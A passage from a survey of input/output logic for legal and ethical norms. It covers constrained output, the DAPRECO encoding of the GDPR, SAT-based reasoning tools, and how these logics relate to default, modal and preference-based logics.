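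The choice of out3 matters as much as the ranking. Norm 7 yields that the ruling is unsound, and out3 feeds this back in as an input. Together with the facts, it implies that the ECJ acts *ultra vires*, which triggers norm 1. Out1 and out2 don't reuse outputs this way, so nothing establishes that the ECJ acted *ultra vires*, and the cautious reading requires the German court to follow the ruling even without a ranking. The paper mentions only that some outputs are lost under out1 and out2.

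Norms 6 to 9 are constitutive, since they classify a ruling and don't require anybody to do anything. But the encoding puts them in the same code as the duties, so "the ruling is unsound" is derived as something that ought to be the case. The practical reason is that constrained output resolves conflicts by removing norms, never facts. If the encoder entered both courts' views as facts, the input would contradict itself and no part of the code could be consistent with it. An encoder could instead put the two views into separate versions of K and compute the duties for each.

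The facts about abstract and concrete assessments are central to the legal argument, but they don't affect any of these results. They imply that the German court criticised the ECJ for omitting a step that the ECJ was not allowed to take. If the ECJ had assessed adequacy, it would have violated norm 3, because that assessment isn't abstract. Constrained output would then set norm 3 aside, and the other norms would make the ruling sound and require the German court to follow it. So in this encoding, the ECJ could have bound the German court by exceeding its own role.

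### The data protection regulation

The DAPRECO knowledge base encodes much of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Robaldo and colleagues report 966 formulas, made up of 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive norms. When they published it, it was the largest collection of input/output logic formulas available online. Robaldo built it in about four months, using a program that links passages of the regulation to formulas. The project left out Articles 51 to 76, on supervisory authorities, because its purpose was to check the organisations that process personal data.

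Propositional logic is too coarse for representing statutes and court cases. Suppose Alice consents to the use of her data, but a company uses Bob's. A pair from "someone has consented" to "the processing is lawful" would make the use of Bob's data lawful, because it can't express that the person who consents must be the person whose data the company uses.

Reified input/output logic replaces the propositional sentences with formulas about individuals. Reifying something means treating it as a thing, so "Alice gives consent" becomes an event, c, and a separate statement places c at a time t. Other formulas can then refer to c, which is useful for Article 7(1), which requires controllers (the organisations that decide how to use the data) to be able to demonstrate that a person has consented.

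Each body and head is normally a flat list of such statements joined by "and". Even "or" and "not" become relations between events, and a separate set of definitions gives their meaning. Robaldo and colleagues hope that lawyers with little training in logic can help write the flat formulas while specialists handle the definitions.

In simplified form, the norm for consent under Article 6 is

for every e: (e is a use of a person's data and that person has consented to its purpose, e is lawful) ∈ K.

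The words "for every e" stand outside the pair so that its body and head refer to the same event. Under Article 5, every use of personal data ought to be lawful. The norm about consent helps determine whether a controller has fulfilled this duty, but doesn't trigger it. That norm captures only part of Article 6, under which a use is lawful only if at least one of several grounds applies. To detect violations, the encoder also needs a norm that classifies any use without such a ground as unlawful.

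For online services offered directly to children, Article 8 requires a parent's consent if the child is under 16, though member states may set a lower age, down to 13. DAPRECO therefore makes the norm about consent apply only if no exception can be derived. This condition uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when it cannot be derived. If a person's age is unknown, we can conclude that their own consent makes the use of their data lawful. If we then learn that the person is 12, we can no longer conclude this. By contrast, new facts never remove an output under the basic output operations.

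This also determines who benefits when information is missing. Here an unknown age counts in the controller's favour, whereas a cautious regulator might want the controller to establish the age first. Robaldo and colleagues think legislation rarely needs a ranking of norms, because legislators write the exceptions they foresee into the text. They would use rankings only where people must work out which rule prevails, as in the bond-buying case.

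**Duties that depend on duties.** Under Article 17(2), controllers who have made personal data public and are obliged to erase it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are using it. The condition of this norm is itself an obligation, which an ordinary pair cannot express. DAPRECO therefore gives each obligation and permission a companion in K. When the obligation applies, its companion adds the fact that the person is obliged, which is a normative proposition rather than a norm. The norm about informing others can then use this fact. One companion for each of the 347 obligations and permissions would account for more than half of the constitutive norms. Anyone who amends a duty must also amend its companion.

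**Rival interpretations.** Under the GDPR, a company that processes data on a controller's behalf must notify the controller of a data breach without undue delay. Robaldo and colleagues imagine three courts that disagree about whether unauthorised access counts as a breach. An Italian court holds that it does. A Spanish court holds that it does only if there was also a breach of security causally linked to the access. A French court accepts the Italian view except for security tests. DAPRECO adds the disputed assumption as a condition of the constitutive norm, records each ruling separately, and marks the rulings as mutually exclusive. The user has to choose one, because applying the Italian and Spanish rulings together would make the institutional facts contradictory.

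DAPRECO leaves vague terms vague. For example, controllers must give people information in "clear and plain language", and the encoding represents this with an undefined property called "clearness". Robaldo and colleagues expect later guidelines and codes of conduct to supply further constitutive norms. They give one themselves, linking the GDPR to a security standard for cloud services that requires companies to report unauthorised access "promptly". If unauthorised access counts as a breach, a company that complies with the standard also complies with the GDPR's duty to notify the controller.

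### An outside check

In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić converted all 966 formulas into a temporal logic, which has operators such as "at some time in the past". They wanted the formulas for an enforcer, a program that monitors another system and blocks or triggers its actions to keep them lawful. They found no documentation for DAPRECO's predicates and no formal semantics for some of the reification, so they had to reconstruct the intended meanings.

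They also found mistakes. In DAPRECO's formula for Article 7(1), the duty to be able to demonstrate consent exists only when the person consents at the same moment as the controller uses the data. A company that obtained consent last year and uses the data today would have no such duty. The conversion probably didn't introduce this error, because the formula that Robaldo and colleagues print for consent under Article 6 also places both events at one time. Lawyers helped validate the formula for Article 7(1). Hublet and colleagues think the lawyers missed the problem because nobody had documented the predicates and the treatment of time was too complicated.

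The corrected formula requires only that the person has previously consented. A program confirmed that an enforcer can guarantee compliance with it by blocking data use whenever the system can't demonstrate consent. Hublet and colleagues revised the formulas for seven articles in this way. No lawyers took part in their study, so the corrections also need legal review.

Their conversion turns the pairs into ordinary implications, so they can no longer be used to work out what someone ought to do after violating a norm. This matters little for an enforcer that prevents every violation, but much more for an auditor examining a company that has already broken the law.

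### Automating the reasoning

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* distinguishes two tasks. One is to check whether a particular statement is obligatory, which is useful for someone with an action in mind. The other is to produce a finite list of statements from which every obligation follows, so that nobody has to guess which obligations to check. The paper's program, rio, does the second task by breaking it down into satisfiability (SAT) problems, for which very efficient solvers already exist. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some assignment of true and false makes every sentence in a set true.

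A norm (a,x) applies exactly when the facts and ¬a can't all be true, so one solver call per norm is enough for out1. For out3, the program adds the heads of the applicable norms to the facts and tests the remaining norms again, until no more apply. The number of calls grows at most with the square of the number of norms.

Out2 is harder to compute in this way because a norm can matter even when the facts don't establish its body. The program looks for groups of norms where the facts guarantee at least one of the bodies, and joins the heads of each group with "or". In the cottage regulations about ID cards, the norms for owners and non-owners form such a group. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the size of the code. For out4, the program adds the materialized code to the facts and then uses the same method. Checking a single obligation is equally hard in the worst case for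 all four operations, but listing the whole output with this method is much easier for out3 than for out2 or out4.

To compute constrained output, the program first tests whether the output of the full set of norms is consistent with the constraints. If a set fails, the program tests each set made by removing one norm from it. In the worst case it has to test every subset, which means 512 subsets for the nine norms in the bond-buying case.

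The paper's outline of this procedure omits a necessary step, discarding any set contained in a larger one that has passed. For the cottage with a dog, the outline as printed would keep the empty set as well as the norm requiring a fence and a sign, so the cautious reading would require nothing. The three sets reported for the bond-buying case are all maximal, so those results don't show this fault.

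Users should also be careful with the bold reading, because Rio's result can differ from the definition. Under the definition, the German court in the bond-buying case has incompatible duties, but not everything is obligatory. Rio pools the outputs before drawing conclusions from them, so it reports a contradiction, from which everything follows.

Sun and Robaldo proved in 2017 that constrained output is in general harder to compute than the unconstrained operations. Both readings of constrained output belong to the second level of a hierarchy of complexity classes. As far as anyone knows, even a program that could solve each satisfiability problem instantly might have to solve exponentially many of them. Robaldo and colleagues consider this better than the situation in STIT logic, a logic of agency based on possible worlds, which is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question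 about it correctly.

These results hold for propositional logic and don't automatically carry over to DAPRECO. Robaldo and colleagues expect its flat formulas to be easy to process when there are finitely many individuals, with the difficulty depending on the background definitions. They left the proof, and the programs for reasoning with DAPRECO, to later work. Robaldo has since modelled the reified logic in SHACL, a web standard for checking data (*Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL*, 2021). Rio handles only propositional codes. The paper on Rio gives no running times and leaves an extensive evaluation for later, because there are few test problems and no comparable programs. There is therefore little evidence about how well the method would work on a code the size of the GDPR.

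*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a more general approach called LogiKEy. It uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals and is rich enough to define other logics. The user defines a logic of norms in it, encodes a statute in that logic, and then applies the statute to cases. Existing programs such as Isabelle/HOL search for proofs and counterexamples. If a result looks wrong, the user can change the encoding of the statute or the logic of norms, since LogiKEy isn't tied to a particular logic of norms.

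One intended use of these encodings is to control autonomous systems. For example, a smart home that processes personal data could check a planned action against the GDPR before carrying it out. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a proof search may never end, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often didn't hinder their case studies.

An earlier embedding of input/output logic in higher-order logic covers only out2 and out4, which it translates into modal logics. It doesn't cover out3, which the bond-buying case uses and DAPRECO adapts. Farjami and Pasetto's more recent work in Isabelle/HOL adds the definitions of constrained output.

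Proof assistants can also help people write the formulas. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes courses where students turn informal statements, including legal rules, into formulas. Language models can now provide a first draft of the formulas, and the software then looks for proofs and counterexamples. If a conclusion that should follow from a statute has a counterexample, something may be missing from the encoding. But a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, which may still misrepresent the statute.

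### Choices the programs leave to people

The first line of a rio input file sets the output operation. It can also turn on throughput, select the cautious or bold reading, and supply constraints and a ranking of the norms. These choices are at least easy for another person to see and change.

Choices about the content of the formulas are harder to spot. In the bond-buying case, the encoder treated the step from unsound work to acting *ultra vires* as a fact, but treated the courts' views of soundness as norms. Norms 7 and 8 also refer specifically to the bond purchases and contain each court's conclusion about them. The encoding therefore can't be used to test whether omitting an assessment of adequacy makes rulings unsound in general. Another encoder might look for a general rule about sound legal method and derive the verdict on the bond ruling from it.

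Encoders can disagree about basic concepts too. In DAPRECO, data processing is based on a purpose, which the person's consent authorises. Hublet and colleagues object that, in the GDPR's wording, processing is based on consent, and they change the predicates to match. Their approach follows the wording of the law closely, but they note that some applications may need a stricter condition that guarantees compliance.

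Hublet and colleagues propose that a lawyer and a technical expert write the formulas together, starting with a documented list of predicates. A program can check whether the result is enforceable, but people have to judge whether it captures an acceptable reading of the law and whether other experts can understand it. Robaldo and colleagues plan to use online questionnaires to ask a wide range of specialists such questions. If enough of them support a proposed link between the GDPR and a technical standard, the project will treat it as "acceptable", but will still allow for incompatible interpretations that may be accepted later.

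## How do these logics relate to default, modal and preference-based logics?

Logicians have linked input/output logic to default logic, belief revision, modal logic and preference-based logic, but each link covers only part of the family. The translations into ordinary modal logic leave out constrained output, and the other links require throughput, which returns the facts as outputs. If translations into older logics covered the whole family, the pairs would be little more than a new notation. Much of the software for input/output logic works by such translation.

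### Default logic and belief revision

Default logic deals with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". People withdraw conclusions drawn from these rules when they learn more. In Raymond Reiter's 1980 version, a default lets you draw its conclusion if you accept its prerequisite and its justification is consistent with your beliefs.

Belief revision is the study of how to change a set of beliefs to fit new information. Its standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson. A maxichoice revision keeps one maximal part of the old beliefs that is consistent with the new information, then adds that information.

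David Poole's 1988 default system is simpler than Reiter's. It has a set of facts and a list of hypotheses. An extension is a set of beliefs that someone might reasonably hold, and it contains whatever follows from the facts together with a maximal set of hypotheses consistent with those facts.

In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre proved that constrained output includes both Poole's extensions and maxichoice revisions as special cases. When the operation is out4⁺, the constraints are the facts, and every norm is unconditional, the members of the outfamily are the maxichoice revisions of m(G), the materialized code, by the facts. They are also Poole's extensions with m(G) as the hypotheses.

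For example, suppose you expect the shop to be open and the bus to be running, so G = {(⊤,s), (⊤,b)}. Then you learn that at least one of these is false. The maxfamily has two members, {(⊤,s)} and {(⊤,b)}. In one output the shop is open and the bus isn't running, and in the other the bus is running and the shop isn't open. Giving up one belief, or one of Poole's hypotheses, leads to the same two results.

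The match holds because out4⁺ collapses into classical logic, with out4⁺(G,A) = Cn(m(G) ∪ A). Looking for maximal parts of the code therefore amounts to looking for maximal sets of material conditionals consistent with the facts. The same reasoning extends the match with Poole to conditional norms, with each norm becoming a hypothesis a→x.

The complaint that constrained output depends on the wording of the code also applies to revising a list of beliefs in this way. Someone who believes "there is no fence" and "there is no dog" and then sees a dog can keep the first belief. Someone whose only belief is "there is no fence or dog" has to give up all of it. The drafter of the cottage regulations faces the same problem.

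The match with Reiter is less exact. Makinson and van der Torre read the norm (a,x) as what Reiter calls a normal default, with a as the prerequisite and x as both the justification and the conclusion. They proved that Reiter's extensions are exactly the maximal members of the outfamily for out3⁺, those that no other member properly contains.

In Makinson's Möbius strip example about dinner invitations, Reiter's default logic yields only one of the three members of the outfamily. The code is {(a,b), (b,c), (c,¬a)}, and the input is a, meaning you have invited Alice. With throughput, the outfamily consists of Cn(a,b,c), Cn(a,b) and Cn(a). Reiter's logic starts from a, adds b, then adds c, and can't apply the last default because ¬a contradicts a, so its only extension is Cn(a,b,c).

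The other two outputs exist because constrained output removes norms from the code, whereas Reiter's logic keeps every default and leaves some unapplied. Removing (b,c) gives Cn(a,b). The remaining code is maximal because putting (b,c) back would trigger (c,¬a) and cause a contradiction. Reiter's logic would require adding c, since b has been derived and c can be added consistently.

The repair considered earlier for the cautious reading was to discard every output that is part of a larger one. When throughput is on, this therefore amounts to adopting Reiter's logic. It has the same drawback in Horty's example of the heating and the window, where it excludes the option of leaving the heating off.

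Throughput seriously limits both results. The norm (l,¬l), "if the light is on, turn it off", makes sense, and unconstrained out1 derives the duty from it. As a normal default it is useless, because its conclusion always contradicts its prerequisite. Makinson and van der Torre concentrated on operations without throughput because their subject was norms.

The result also covers only normal defaults. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) give an example with three more general defaults: conclude p unless q, conclude q unless r, and conclude r unless p. These have no extension in Reiter's logic. If you conclude only p, nothing prevents you from concluding q, which then removes the support for p. Starting with q or r fails similarly. Constrained output can't fail this way when the facts are consistent, because even the empty code passes the test. Piazza and Sabatini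 use Witold Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic, which gives the example three extensions, one for each conclusion.

### Modal logic

Makinson and van der Torre already characterised output operations with modal operators in 2000. As Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas report, their translations covered out2 and out4. The norm (a,x) becomes a→□x, where □ is the operator that ordinarily means "necessarily". A sentence y is in out2(G,b) if it meets two conditions:

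- □y follows from b and the translated norms in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics. In K, if y follows from some sentences, then □y follows from those sentences with □ in front of each.
- y follows from the heads of all the norms together.

For out4, the logic KT replaces K. It adds the axiom T, □x→x, so that whatever is necessary is true.

The regulations about ID cards become o→□i, ¬o→□i and i→□k. Without any facts, K yields □i, since the person either owns the cottage or doesn't. It doesn't yield i, so □k doesn't follow from the third conditional. KT also derives i from □i, and then □k from i. K's result matches that of out2, where the person only has to have a card, and KT's matches that of out4, where the person also has to carry it.

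The condition about heads matters when the modal premises contradict each other and so imply everything. In KT this happens whenever somebody breaks a norm. If someone travels (a) without a ticket (¬x), then a→□x and T give x, which contradicts ¬x. Only the condition about heads then limits the output, so out4 gives everything the heads imply and thus applies the whole code to such a traveller.

T also explains ghost contraposition. If x is false, then □x is false, so a→□x implies ¬a. This can trigger another norm whose condition is ¬a, although ¬a itself doesn't become an obligation. In K, ¬□x doesn't follow from ¬x, so out2 doesn't have this problem.

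If □ meant "it ought to be that", T would imply that everybody always does what they ought to do. So for out4, □ is a way to calculate the output, not a plausible account of obligation. The case of out2 is different, since Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate input/output logics into KD, which is standard deontic logic.

Out1 and out3 were harder to translate into ordinary modal logic. In 2013 van der Torre and Parent thought such a translation would be difficult, if it was possible at all. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas found one ten years later, using their models with several input worlds.

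Separate copies of each letter, for the facts and for what ought to be the case, can replace the modal operators. For example, a₁ can stand for "you are in fact travelling by metro", x₁ for "you in fact hold a ticket" and x₀ for "ideally, you hold a ticket". For out2, the ticket rule becomes a₁→x₀. A fare dodger's situation is a₁ and ¬x₁, which doesn't contradict x₀. Makinson and van der Torre gave such a reduction for out2 and out4. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas extend it to out1 and out3 by using several copies of the letters for facts, so that a norm applies only if its body is true in every copy.

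This challenges the framework's novelty more than the modal translation does, because if two vocabularies and ordinary logic are enough, there may be no need to write pairs. One reason to prefer pairs is that a₁→x₀ has a truth value and the ticket rule doesn't. That reason is philosophical, though, and the calculation is the same either way.

Constrained output gives a better reason, because it depends on how a code divides its requirements into norms. In K, □¬(f∨d) is equivalent to □¬f∧□¬d, so one norm against fences and dogs has the same modal content as two separate norms. Constrained output treats these codes differently once there is a dog, so no translation that depends only on the logical content of the translated code can reproduce it. The adaptive logics of Straßer, Beirlaen and van de Putte cover constrained output, but they replace ordinary modal consequence with dynamic proofs.

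The modal translations are still useful in practice because the embedding of out2 and out4 in higher-order logic is based on them. In *I/O Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues tested the embedding on moral luck, the problem of whether people deserve blame for outcomes they didn't control.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

In Bengt Hansson's preference-based logic, x is obligatory given a if x is true in all the best worlds where a is true. This handles broken norms well. If Smith kills Jones, the best remaining worlds are those where he does it gently.

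Horty objected that preference-based logic handles exceptions badly. In the asparagus example, you don't eat with your fingers in the best worlds overall, but you do in the best worlds where you are served asparagus. So no world with asparagus can be among the best overall. The logic therefore implies that you ought not to be served asparagus, merely because asparagus is an exception to the rule against eating with your fingers.

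Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, uses two rankings of worlds. The first ranks them by goodness. A world is at least as good as another if every norm it violates is also violated in the other. A general norm doesn't count as violated where a more specific norm overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers doesn't make a world worse. The second ranks worlds by how normal they are, using statements such as "you aren't normally served asparagus".

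Roughly, on Parent's definition, x is obligatory given a if at least one of the most normal worlds with both a and x is better than, or not comparable with, each of the most normal worlds with a but not x. The general ban on using your fingers then still holds, as does a rule about putting your napkin on your lap when asparagus arrives, but asparagus itself is no longer forbidden.

Parent also translates part of this theory into constrained input/output logic. The result is exact under these conditions:

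- There are no statements about normality, so only the ranking by goodness matters.
- The code contains finitely many obligations.
- Every consistent propositional sentence is true in some world of the model.
- The body of each norm also excludes the conditions of any norms that override it.
- The output operation is out4⁺, with the input as the constraint and the cautious reading.

Under these conditions, x is obligatory given a in Hansson's sense if and only if x belongs to every member of the outfamily for a. This holds because a world violates a rewritten norm exactly when it makes the corresponding plain conditional false. The best worlds where a is true are therefore those that satisfy a maximal set of these conditionals, and each such set corresponds to a member of the maxfamily. Poole's system also selects maximal sets of conditionals, so both his approach and Hansson's correspond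 to constrained out4⁺.

Let f stand for using your fingers, a for asparagus and n for the napkin. The rewritten code is then {(¬a,¬f), (a,f), (⊤,n)}. If you are served asparagus, the output is Cn(a,f,n), which is correct except that it includes a, because throughput returns the input. If nothing is known about the food, the output contains n and "fingers if and only if asparagus", but not ¬f, the general ban on using your fingers. Parent added the ranking by normality to preserve that ban, and the translation omits the ranking.

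For Parent's own definition of obligation, still without normality, the proof shows only that whatever constrained output requires is obligatory, provided the condition is possible. A direct conflict shows that the converse fails. If the code both requires and forbids you to honour your mother, Parent's definition makes both honouring her and not honouring her obligatory, since neither kind of world is better than the other, while the cautious reading requires neither.

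The translation supports the view that constrained output and preference logic share a common core, but that core is the operation that collapses into classical logic. The translation doesn't show that a ranking of worlds could replace out1 or out3. Like the modal translations, it has a practical benefit, since Sun and Robaldo's upper bound on the difficulty of constrained output now also applies to this version of Hansson's logic.

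### Changing the underlying logic

All of these comparisons use classical logic to process the code's inputs and outputs. Replacing it with another logic shows which features belong to the input/output framework and which come from classical logic.

In intuitionistic logic, a statement holds only if it has a proof or other adequate justification. Parent and colleagues' intuitionistic version replaces the maximally consistent sets in the definitions of out2 and out4 with saturated sets. A saturated set is consistent, contains all its consequences, and contains b or c whenever it contains b∨c. Unlike a maximally consistent set, it can omit both b and ¬b.

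Intuitionistic out2 therefore allows reasoning by cases from an established disjunction, but not from excluded middle alone. If customs inspectors have established that a crate comes from Peru or Chile, every saturated set containing that fact contains one of the two origins, so the logic requires a health certificate. In the cottage example without facts, nothing establishes "owner or not owner", so intuitionistic out2 doesn't require an ID card. A court that wants evidence for each alternative would still find the rule too generous.

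Changing the logic also blocks ghost contraposition. In an example that Parent and colleagues take from Hansen, a mother tells her child to wear a raincoat if it rains and a best suit if it doesn't. The suit is in the laundry. Classical out4 concludes that the child ought to wear the raincoat, whatever the weather:

- If it is raining, the raincoat norm applies directly.
- If it isn't raining, the child ought to wear the suit. Treating this duty as fulfilled contradicts the fact that the child isn't wearing the suit, and the contradiction triggers the raincoat norm as well.

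The intuitionistic version doesn't combine the two cases, since the facts don't establish that it is either raining or not. This remedy is fragile, because the duty to wear the raincoat returns if someone adds "it is raining or it isn't" to the input. The definition of intuitionistic out4 also needs repair. When consistent facts break a norm, as with a traveller who has no ticket, no saturated set meets the definition's requirements, so there are no sets to intersect.

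Parent and colleagues also checked which logical principles their completeness proofs need. The proof for out1 needs little beyond the rules for "and" and for logical truths. The proofs for out2 and out3 also use the deduction theorem, by which b follows from A together with a exactly when a→b follows from A. None of the three seems to need the principle that everything follows from a contradiction, so the results probably hold in Johansson's minimal logic, which lacks it. They wouldn't carry over to relevance logic, where adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

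Minimal logic is a poor remedy for deontic explosion because a contradiction still implies the negation of every sentence. If you ought to honour your mother and ought not to, it would follow that you ought not to burn down the barn and also ought not to refrain from burning it down.

An algebraic approach allows for more general changes. It treats sentences as elements of an algebra, with b ≤ a meaning that a follows from b. A second relation, a ≺ x, means that the code requires x given a. A subordination algebra is one where ≺ satisfies these conditions:

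- ⊥ ≺ ⊥ and ⊤ ≺ ⊤.
- If b ≤ a, a ≺ x and x ≤ y, then b ≺ y.
- If a ≺ x and a ≺ y, then a ≺ x∧y.
- If a ≺ x and b ≺ x, then a∨b ≺ x.

The second condition combines SI and WO, and the last two are AND and OR. Together with the first condition, these are exactly the rules of Bochman's causal version of out2. Replacing the classical algebra with a weaker one changes the logic (≤) but not the conditions on the code (≺).

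Mathematicians also use such relations to describe space, where a ≺ x can mean that region a lies well inside region x. *Correspondence and Inverse Correspondence for Input/Output Logic and Region-Based Theories of Space* (2024) studies the two subjects together and relates conditions on ≺ to modal axioms. The analogy is limited because a region that lies well inside another is also part of it, so a ≺ x implies a ≤ x. For norms, this would mean that a code could only require what the facts already imply.

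### Proof systems

Piazza and Sabatini criticise input/output logics for being "at a relatively early stage in the development of robust and comprehensive proof systems". The original derivation rules make it easy to check a finished derivation but give little guidance on finding one. To use CT, for example, one must first guess which intermediate obligation will help.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas solve this problem for the four basic operations and their causal versions with sequent calculi, systems that work backwards from the desired conclusion. To derive (b,y) under the causal version of out2, one removes a norm (a,x) from the code and derives two pairs from the remaining norms:

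- (b∧¬a, y), which covers the case where the norm doesn't apply
- (b, x→y), which assumes that the norm's requirement is part of the ideal

A branch succeeds when the condition of its pair is a contradiction or the requirement is a logical truth. For the original out2, the heads of all the norms together must also imply y.

To show that the ID card is obligatory without any facts, we start with the goal (⊤,i) and remove the norm (o,i), leaving only the norms (¬o,i) and (i,k). This produces two pairs, (¬o,i) and (⊤, i→i). The second succeeds at once. For the first, we remove the norm (¬o,i), which produces one pair with the contradictory condition ¬o∧¬¬o and another with the requirement i→i, so both succeed.

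The other operations need small changes. Out1 replaces the first pair with a check that b implies a, since out1 doesn't allow reasoning by cases. Out3 and out4 add x to the condition of the second pair, so that the obligation can trigger further norms. Each step removes a norm, so the search always ends. If it fails, one can construct a situation that shows why y isn't obligatory.

The criticism is therefore out of date for unconstrained obligations, but it has more force for codes with broken or conflicting norms. Parent and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the proof methods for permission and constrained output lacked soundness and completeness theorems. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre have since proved completeness for static permission in seven systems. The adaptive logics of Straßer and colleagues provide proofs for constrained output, though the conclusions of these proofs can be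 provisional. Piazza and Sabatini mention a recent proposal that uses hypersequents, which handle several sequents side by side.

Their own system attaches to each sequent one set of conditions that must follow from the assumptions and another set that must not. For example, a rule that men ought to wear tefillin (small boxes containing scripture) when they pray, except at night, requires "he is praying" and "he is male" to follow, and "it is night" not to follow. One can then check exceptions at each step without first computing every maximal part of the code.

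Piazza and Sabatini's system doesn't fully replace constrained output, because they prove completeness only for the bold reading. They defend this choice by arguing that a cautious reasoner would reject too many reasonable obligations. But the cautious reading is also harder to capture in a proof, since one consistent set of norms is enough to establish a bold obligation, whereas a cautious one must hold in every member of the outfamily. Like input/output logic, their system treats norms as rules for passing from conditions to requirements, not as sentences that are true or false.

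## Is there a single correct logic of norms?

None of the translations into older logics covers the whole input/output family, so its members remain different logics. Someone who says that there are many logics of norms could mean any of three things:

- The framework can define many logics, which is a mathematical fact.
- Different applications need different logics, which is a claim about use.
- No logic of norms is correct for all normative reasoning, which is a philosophical claim.

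Input/output logic includes mathematically distinct operations, such as out1 and out3, which can give different outputs for the same code and facts. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues note that Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 as a framework for many systems. But the existence of many operations does little by itself to show that more than one is correct, since it is just as easy to define a useless operation that never makes anything obligatory.

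In their 2017 paper on detachment, Parent and van der Torre write that there are many logics of obligation and permission, and that the choice among them depends on the application. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also allows for rival systems, because different contexts, such as law and technology, may need different approaches.

Parent and van der Torre don't take a side on the philosophical claim. In the same paper, they call it an open problem whether one formal method, or even one framework, could serve all disciplines. Linguists need an account of "ought" that fits into a theory of whole sentences, while people who encode law need permissions, constitutive norms and a way to handle conflicts. People may need several logics today even if a more general logic, which nobody has found yet, would include them all.

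### What the logics disagree about

Input/output logics differ in at least six choices about which rule or method to adopt. For each rule or method, there is an example that favours it and another that counts against it.

| Choice | Example in favour | Example against |
|---|---|---|
| Reason by cases (OR) | A crate from either Peru or Chile needs a health certificate | Rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought not to block a shaft |
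| Chain obligations (CT) | A thief can't hold office just because a clerk forgot to record the theft | People who don't exercise have no duty to eat heartily |
| Weaken obligations (WO) | A duty to drive on the right and not kill includes a duty not to kill | A duty to sing and dance doesn't include a duty to dance alone |
| Conjoin obligations (AND) | "Honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother" together require honouring your father and not your mother | Duties to honour your mother and not to honour her shouldn't add up to a duty to do both |
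| Constrain the output by the facts | A cottage that has a dog ought to have a fence and a sign | Someone who isn't keeping a promise to phone, but still could, ought to phone |
| Return facts as outputs (ID) | A signed contract makes the buyer an owner, and the signature must remain available to trigger the duty to register | Travelling by metro doesn't make it your duty to travel by metro |

These choices give 64 combinations but fewer distinct logics, because out2 and out4 become the same operation once ID is added. Other combinations are of little use, since AND and WO together make everything obligatory when norms conflict.

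The crate and the miners strongly support the claim about use, because the norms of customs law depend on where goods come from, while those of a rescue depend on what the rescuers know. The examples about constraints support it less, because a single application can need two calculations. For instance, a court dealing with a broken promise may want to know both which duty the defendant violated and what the defendant ought to do now.

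### A proposed common core

Parent and van der Torre also look for what all these logics should have in common. They list ten properties of an output operation and consider six necessary and four optional.

| Property | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Factual detachment | If (a,x) is in G, then x is in out(G,a) | required |
| Violation detection | If x is in out(G,A), it is still there after ¬x is added to the facts | required |
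| Substitution | Replacing a basic sentence by another sentence throughout the code, facts and output preserves the result | required |
| Replacement of equivalents | Logically equivalent wordings of a fact, norm or obligation are interchangeable | required |
| Implication | The output contains nothing beyond Cn(m(G) ∪ A) | required |
| Non-explosion | Every obligation that the facts don't violate comes from a part of the code whose output is consistent with the facts | required |
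| Conjunction | If x and y are in the output, so is x∧y | optional |
| Factual monotony | Adding facts never removes an obligation | optional |
| Norm monotony | Adding norms never removes an obligation | optional |
| Norm induction | Adding a derived pair to the code as a norm changes no output | optional |

Factual detachment is weak in that it applies only when the sole fact is exactly the norm's body. But it is still a strong requirement when two norms with the same body conflict, because the output must then contain both heads. Violation detection reflects the view that real obligations are ones people can violate, and that violating an obligation doesn't cancel it.

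Substitution and replacement of equivalents keep the result from depending on arbitrary choices of notation. Suppose passengers with dogs must hold a ticket and must use a lead. An operation that returned "hold a ticket and use a lead" but not "use a lead and hold a ticket" would fail both conditions. An operation can satisfy replacement of equivalents without satisfying WO, because replacement doesn't require the output to contain everything that follows from an obligation.

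Of the six required properties, implication and non-explosion limit what an operation may output, while the other four specify what it must output or preserve. Under implication, an operation may output only what would follow if the norms were ordinary conditionals.

Out1, out2, out3 and out4 all have both AND and WO, so by the impossibility result for those two rules they fail the non-explosion condition. If a code both requires and forbids honouring your mother, for example, these operations make it obligatory to burn down the barn. They satisfy the other nine properties. They also meet the non-explosion condition whenever the output of the whole code is consistent with the facts, so they fail it only when norms conflict or somebody has broken one.

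The six required properties are therefore a proposal for reform rather than a description of what existing logics share, and they rule out the four logics the framework began with.

Constrained output avoids explosion. But when the facts serve as the constraints, it fails violation detection on both readings, because no output can contain a duty that the facts violate. The cautious reading also fails factual detachment, because it yields neither norm's head when two norms conflict directly.

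Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot raised this objection in 1996 against other theories in which a violated obligation disappears. If having a fence cancels the duty not to have one, it is hard to see how the logic can record that the owner has broken a rule. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* repeats the objection, but its translation into constrained output also uses the facts as constraints. It follows Bengt Hansson in treating the facts as settled, so that what people ought to do must be compatible with them. Hansson's own preference-based logic also fails to detect violations, because if a driver is speeding, the best worlds it considers are all ones in which the driver is speeding.

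With out1 and the bold reading, leaving the set of constraints empty restores violation detection, but non-explosion fails. After Smith has killed Jones, the ban on killing yields "either don't kill or whistle" again, and only by contradicting the facts.

The two systems without WO in Parent and van der Torre's *Sing and Dance!* have all ten properties. One chains obligations by ACT and the other doesn't chain them, so someone who accepts all ten properties still has to choose a logic.

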